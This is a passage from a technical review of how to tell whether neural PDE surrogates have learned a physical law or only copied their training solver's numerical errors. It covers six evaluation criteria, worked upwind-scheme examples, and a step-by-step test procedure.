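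Any damping the audit finds could also come from the network's own spectral bias. *Correcting Neural Operator Spectral Bias via Diffusion Posterior Sampling with Sparse Observations* (2026) found that another network reproduced about 90 percent of the height of the longest waves in its reference data, but almost none of the height of the shortest.

Patel's later work isolates solver-specific content by comparing networks trained on different schemes, but it measures only their outputs. To find where a network stores a scheme's error, a researcher could apply a sparse autoencoder to two such networks, look for features that differ, and transfer them from one network to the other. If those features carry the error, transferring them from a Crank–Nicolson network to an upwind one should replace the upwind network's damping with a delay.

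## What each criterion for learning a law can show on simulated data

Researchers offer six main kinds of evidence that a network has learned a physical law: it predicts held-out data accurately, works from new starting states or parameters, conserves the right quantities, yields the right equation, responds correctly to an intervention, or contains internal variables that match physical ones. Below, "solver copy" means a network that reproduces its training solver, including the solver's errors. A solver copy can pass all six tests if the same code supplies the answers.

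### The roles of a solver in one study

Köhler distinguishes five roles that a solver can play when researchers train and test a surrogate:

- It produces the training data.
- It supplies the reference against which testers score the surrogate.
- It runs inside the training loop, for instance as a coarse solver whose output the network corrects.
- It provides the baseline that the surrogate has to beat on speed or accuracy.
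- It is the classical method that the network's architecture resembles. Convolutional networks resemble finite differences, and Fourier operators resemble spectral methods. This solver never has to run, but the resemblance affects which rule training finds.

In the usual experiment, one solver produces the data, the reference and the baseline. The network that follows the law more closely can then get the worse score. Suppose two networks predict the four-crest wave on 64 cells, which returns with 8 percent of its height under the upwind solver and 100 percent in the exact solution. Network A predicts 95 percent and network B predicts 10 percent. Their errors are 87 and 2 percentage points when measured against the solver, but 5 and 90 when measured against the exact solution.

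Suppose two networks are scored against the same solver, whose error is s. Replacing the solver with the exact solution would change each network's score by at most s, so their ranking is correct whenever the scores differ by more than 2s. For the same reason, a network whose error against the solver is larger than s must also be wrong about the law, though a smaller error may not show that it is right.

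The baseline matters for a different claim, that the surrogate is worth using. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) compares a surrogate with a classical solver of equal error, because surrogates are typically low-fidelity and classical solvers also run faster at lower accuracy. It then calculates how many runs are needed before the compute saved equals the compute used for data generation and training. Köhler cites a 2024 review by McGreivy and Hakim, which found that reported speedups often shrink or disappear when the surrogate is compared with a well-tuned solver.

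Köhler also lists four ways a test can differ from training: longer rollouts, new states, a different error measure or a different solver. Only changing the solver changes which answers count as correct.

### Six criteria and how to repair them

| Criterion | How a solver copy passes | Change that repairs the test |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out data | The held-out runs contain the same numerical errors | Score both network and solver against a reference solution |
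| New starting states or parameters | The copy reproduces the solver's errors on the new states too | Use a reference solution, and states on which the solver is inaccurate |
| Conserved quantities | The copy conserves whatever the scheme conserves | Compute the physical quantity from its formula, and check whether the learned one changes with the solver step |
| Recovery of the equation | The fit gives the modified equation, and the analyst drops its small extra terms | Keep the small terms, and refit on data from several grids and solver steps |
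| Response to interventions | The solver's own response counts as correct | Choose interventions whose outcome follows from the law without a simulation |
| Internal variables | The solver's finite difference is almost proportional to the true derivative | Fix the scale of the comparison, and test on fast motion |

Accuracy on held-out data can mislead even when the reference simulation is good. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Neural PDE Solvers Learn the Right Dynamics?*, tested networks on Kolmogorov flow, a two-dimensional flow driven by a sine-shaped force. At each step, they advanced the network's current state by one step with a detailed reference simulation and compared the result with the network's next state. This separates the error the network makes in that step from errors carried over from earlier steps. A Fourier operator had the smallest total error over the first 100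 steps, but some of its rollouts blew up after step 140. In the worst case, 50 of 256 rollouts from nearly identical starting states failed. Between steps 60 and 100, those 50 had almost the same total error as the others but clearly higher one-step error. The one-step comparison exposes a bad update rule, but a network that copied the reference simulation perfectly, including its numerical errors, would have zero one-step error.

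Krishnapriyan and colleagues test networks from new starting states, as do Chu and colleagues. Such tests can reveal that a network has learned a rule that holds only for the training states, but a network that has copied the solver will also pass if the same solver generated the reference answers. In Chu and colleagues' benchmark, the networks failed, with average errors of 22 to 44 percent. The simulator in that benchmark is a spectral code that, according to Köhler, solves linear equations on periodic domains without spatial error. The networks' errors are almost certainly much larger than the simulator's, so they are evidence that the networks did not learn the law either.

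Changing a parameter can also reveal that a surrogate has learned the scheme. In the upwind example, if the wave speed changes while the grid and time step stay fixed, the scheme's diffusion coefficient is 0.0029 at speed 0.5, 0.0039 at speed 1, 0.0029 again at speed 1.5, and zero at speed 2. A surrogate that takes the speed as an input and whose diffusion follows this pattern has learned the scheme, because the law has no diffusion at any speed.

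Conservation is a stricter test than prediction error. In *Prediction Is Not Physics*, Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on projectiles, pendulums and springs. The model generates each change of state by gradually removing noise. Its average squared prediction errors were between 0.0003 and 0.006, yet the energy along its rollouts varied 7,500 to 36,000 times as much as in the training data, even with a correction at each step that pushed the model towards constant energy. This variation did not come from the data, which were generated with exact formulas or, for the pendulum, a solver with very tight tolerances.

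A network trained to find a conserved quantity may find the wrong one. Bukowski and colleagues trained a network to produce an output that stayed nearly constant along each trajectory but differed between trajectories. For the pendulum and the spring, the squared correlation between this output and the energy was below 0.001. One likely reason is that the states were only 0.005 time units apart, so many smooth quantities barely changed between them. The spring's position, for example, changes by at most 1.6 percent of its amplitude. When training also compared the output with the true energy at the start of each trajectory, the squared correlation rose to at least 0.996. Even a quantity that stays exactly constant in the simulation may be conserved only by the numerical scheme and not by the physical system. For the spring, symplectic Euler conserves such a quantity, whose level curves are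 tilted ellipses.

An equation recovered from simulated data can look correct because the analyst has removed the terms that the numerical scheme added. Thaler and colleagues kept the small terms and so obtained the modified equation, but many sparse-regression methods discard terms with small coefficients. On upwind data with 64 cells, a cutoff of 0.01 would remove the diffusion term, whose coefficient is 0.0039, and leave the advection equation. That term reduces the amplitude of a four-crest wave by 92 percent in one trip across the domain, so the network would behave quite differently from the published equation, even though that equation is correct. The analyst can also supply the answer through the list of candidate terms. Bukowski and colleagues recovered exact energy formulas by regression, but they had given the method the true energy values and a list containing the right terms.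 They describe the result as a check of the method, not a discovery.

### Interventions and internal variables

Interventions test whether a network has learned how a system responds or only how it usually moves. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained six video models on an object hanging from a shaking support, with no physics term in the training objective. One model, Wan, predicted the motion accurately under new kinds of shaking and with new objects and scenes. When the object started at an angle of 60 degrees, five models predicted the motion correctly when given two seconds of history, but only Wan did so from a single frame. A model can therefore fail an intervention test because it estimates the starting state incorrectly, even if it has learned the dynamics.

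Li, Song and colleagues intervened by slightly changing the starting states. Most networks reproduced how far apart the resulting flows drifted, but not the spatial patterns of the differences. A coarser simulation matched the detailed one much better than the networks did, so limited resolution could not explain the failure.

A network that had copied the solver would have passed this test, because it responds to a disturbance as the solver does. Under the law, a 16-crest ripple added to a long wave travels unchanged, but the upwind solver and its copy both remove 97 percent of the ripple in ten steps.

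Symmetries of the law can be used to test a network by changing its input, without a reference solver. In Burgers' equation, adding the same velocity everywhere makes the pattern move faster but doesn't change its shape. First-order backward differences break this symmetry because their numerical diffusion grows with velocity. With the grid and viscosity used by Mohan and colleagues, raising the velocities on either side of a front from 0 and 2 to 8 and 10 would make the front roughly five times thicker under this scheme. A surrogate whose fronts thicken in this way has probably learned the scheme.

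Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, tested whether a transformer uses speed as an internal variable when predicting a radar signal from the positions of 53 markers on a moving person. By the Doppler law, the frequency shift is 2v/λ, where v is the speed along the line to the radar and λ is the wavelength. The training data contain neither v nor the shift as a separate variable. Chen and colleagues multiplied v by various factors and checked whether the average predicted frequency changed in proportion. They then copied internal activity from the altered runs into the original ones. Half of the network's components were enough to recover 91 percent of its agreement with the law.

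Their radar data were real measurements, so there was no solver to copy. But they computed v as a finite difference between successive positions, and on simulated data the same choice could hide that a network had learned the solver's numerical scheme. For an oscillation that advances 0.1 radians per time step, the finite difference is 0.998 times the true speed, and a probe with an adjustable scale cannot distinguish the two. At 1 radian per step the factor is 0.84, so a probe calibrated on slow motion would show whether the internal variable follows the true speed or the finite difference.

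### When the data can answer the question

None of these repairs helps if the law and the solver give nearly the same answer. Let s again be the solver's error on the quantity tested, and let e be the network's error, meaning its distance from whatever it has learned. A network that has learned the law lies within e of the law and at least s − e from the solver, and the reverse is true of a network that has learned the solver. The solver's error must therefore exceed the network's, and the two cases are certain to look different only when s is more than 2e.

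Suppose the law and the solver differ by s = 10⁻⁶ and the network's error e is 10⁻³. The network's distances from the law and from the solver can then differ by at most 10⁻⁶, a thousandth of its error. Retraining with a new random seed would probably change both distances by much more. Patel's provenance coefficient doesn't help either. If the network's error points in a random direction among 64 grid values, the coefficient typically scatters by about 125 in either direction, while its values for the law and the solver are only 1 apart. The evidence therefore doesn't favor either the law or the solver as what the network learned. The difference also rarely matters in use, because anyone who accepts the network already accepts an error a thousand times larger.

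With s at 10⁻² and the same network, we can clearly tell whether the network learned the law or the solver, because a network that copied the solver would be about 0.001 from the solver and 0.01 from the law.

Köhler reports that surrogates typically stop improving at an error of about 10⁻², and at 10⁻³ in the best cases. For a typical surrogate, the solver's error on the tested quantity therefore has to exceed 2 percent. Many of the clearest experiments use coarse grids and first-order schemes, whose errors are easily that large. Setinek and colleagues observed the limit directly, as their surrogate stopped following the simulator's error near the simulator's most accurate settings. When they requested more accuracy than any training example had, the surrogate's error rose again, so a user could not reach the law by requesting higher accuracy.

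Whether a test can show that a network has learned the solver's error can depend on the quantity measured. On the single-crest wave, the upwind solver removes 0.12 percent of the height per step. If a network has a random error of 0.1 percent per step, its output after one step can't show whether it has learned this loss. Its output after 128 steps can, because the solver has then removed 14 percent of the height, while independent random errors would have grown to only about 1.1 percent. But if the network's error is a steady loss of 0.1 percent per step, it grows to 12 percent, and the longer rollout doesn't help.

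### Is a converged solver the law?

One objection is that a sufficiently converged solver is, for all practical purposes, the law. Much of the evidence supports this. Köhler describes a training method that puts a barely converged solver inside the training loop and adds iterations only when the network stops improving. Training took up to 86 percent fewer solver iterations, and the networks were as accurate as those trained with a fully converged solver, so they evidently could not use the extra precision. If s is far below e, the question of whether a network learned the law or the solver has no practical answer, and it is fair to say that the network learned the law to within e.

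However, finishing the iterations does not remove the truncation error, so, as Köhler notes, a converged solver may not represent the underlying equation accurately. Refining the grid does reduce that error, but a grid fine enough for one quantity may be too coarse for another. With 10,000 cells and σ = 1/2, the upwind scheme reduces a wave's amplitude in one trip around the domain by 0.1 percent if the wave has a single crest, 1.6 percent if it has four and 22 percent if it has 16. Errors in short waves matter even more for derived quantities, because taking a spatial derivative amplifies them. The objection therefore holds only for quantities whose convergence someone has checked.

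### When the scheme is the subgrid model

A different objection comes from turbulence modeling. A large-eddy simulation computes only the eddies its grid can resolve, and usually relies on a subgrid formula for the energy that smaller ones dissipate, as *Neural Network for Subgrid Turbulence Modeling for Large Eddy Simulations* (2025) explains. Developers of implicit large-eddy simulations instead choose a numerical scheme whose own dissipation removes about the right amount of energy. Thaler and colleagues give the design of these schemes as one reason to study truncation errors, and *A data-driven study on Implicit LES using a spectral difference method* (2024) belongs to the same line of work. On this view, the numerical dissipation is part of the model, and there is no separate law at the grid scale for a network to learn.

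The objection is right about the grid scale. Removing the dissipation would bring the solver closer to the equations in its manual but further from the real flow. The exact equations also don't determine what the coarse flow does next. Many fine flows look the same on the coarse grid, so a network can learn at most the average outcome or the range of outcomes.

Researchers can still test the larger eddies. In fully developed turbulence, these eddies set the rate at which energy passes to smaller scales, so halving the grid spacing should leave the total dissipation and the large-scale statistics nearly unchanged. Researchers can compare both with measurements or with a much finer simulation averaged onto the coarse grid. A network trained at one grid spacing may pass this test, but the dissipation it has learned suits only that spacing.

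### A test procedure

The following order puts the checks that can end the investigation early before the expensive ones.

1. Write down the law, including any subgrid formula, and the quantities and range of states that the claim covers.
2. Find a reference, such as an exact solution, a much finer simulation or a symmetry of the law. Measure the solver's error s against it. If no reference exists, use an independent code, which may share some of the solver's errors.
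3. Estimate the network's own error e by training the same architecture on much more accurate data. If that is too expensive, retrain it with several random seeds, which gives a lower estimate. If s is below 2e, look for a quantity on which the solver does worse, such as shorter waves. If there is none, stop.
4. Score the network against both the solver and the reference, using starting states unlike those in training.
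5. Retrain it on data from another scheme or solver step with the same starting states, and check whether its answers change.
6. For a claim about an equation, apply the convergence test to the learner step. Then check that the coefficients settle as the solver's grid spacing and time step shrink.
7. For a claim about nature, compare the network with measurements that nobody used to tune the solver.

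Retraining on new data can take a lot of computation. Setinek and colleagues used about 13,580 processor core-hours to run their most accurate set of airfoil simulations. Using a coarser grid changes the solver with less computation and also increases s.

| Outcome | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| s is below 2e on every quantity tested | "The network predicts these quantities to within this error. The tests do not show whether it learned the law or the solver." |
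| The network is accurate only on states like those in training | "The network fits this dataset." |
| It is closer to the solver than to the reference, and its answers change with the solver | "The network has learned this solver's approximation at this grid spacing and time step." |
| It is closer to the reference than the solver is, but its answers change with the solver | "The network is more accurate than its training solver on these states." |
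| It stays close to the reference on new states, and its answers do not change with the solver | "The network's predictions follow the law to within this error over the tested range." |
| In addition, the extracted coefficients settle at the law's values | "The law can be recovered from the network to this precision." |
| In addition, the predictions match independent measurements | "The law and the network describe this system to within this error over the measured range." |
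| No reference exists, but the network works on several codes | "The result does not depend on which of these codes produced the data." |
| The scheme serves as the subgrid model, and the large-scale statistics match a finer simulation | "The network reproduces the large-scale flow at this grid spacing." |

Patel's upwind networks support only the claim that a network learned a solver's approximation, since networks trained on Crank–Nicolson data behaved differently. Koehler and Thuerey's one-weight diffusion model supports the claim of greater accuracy on the shorter waves, but not the claim that the model follows the law, because its weight depends on which solver produced the data.
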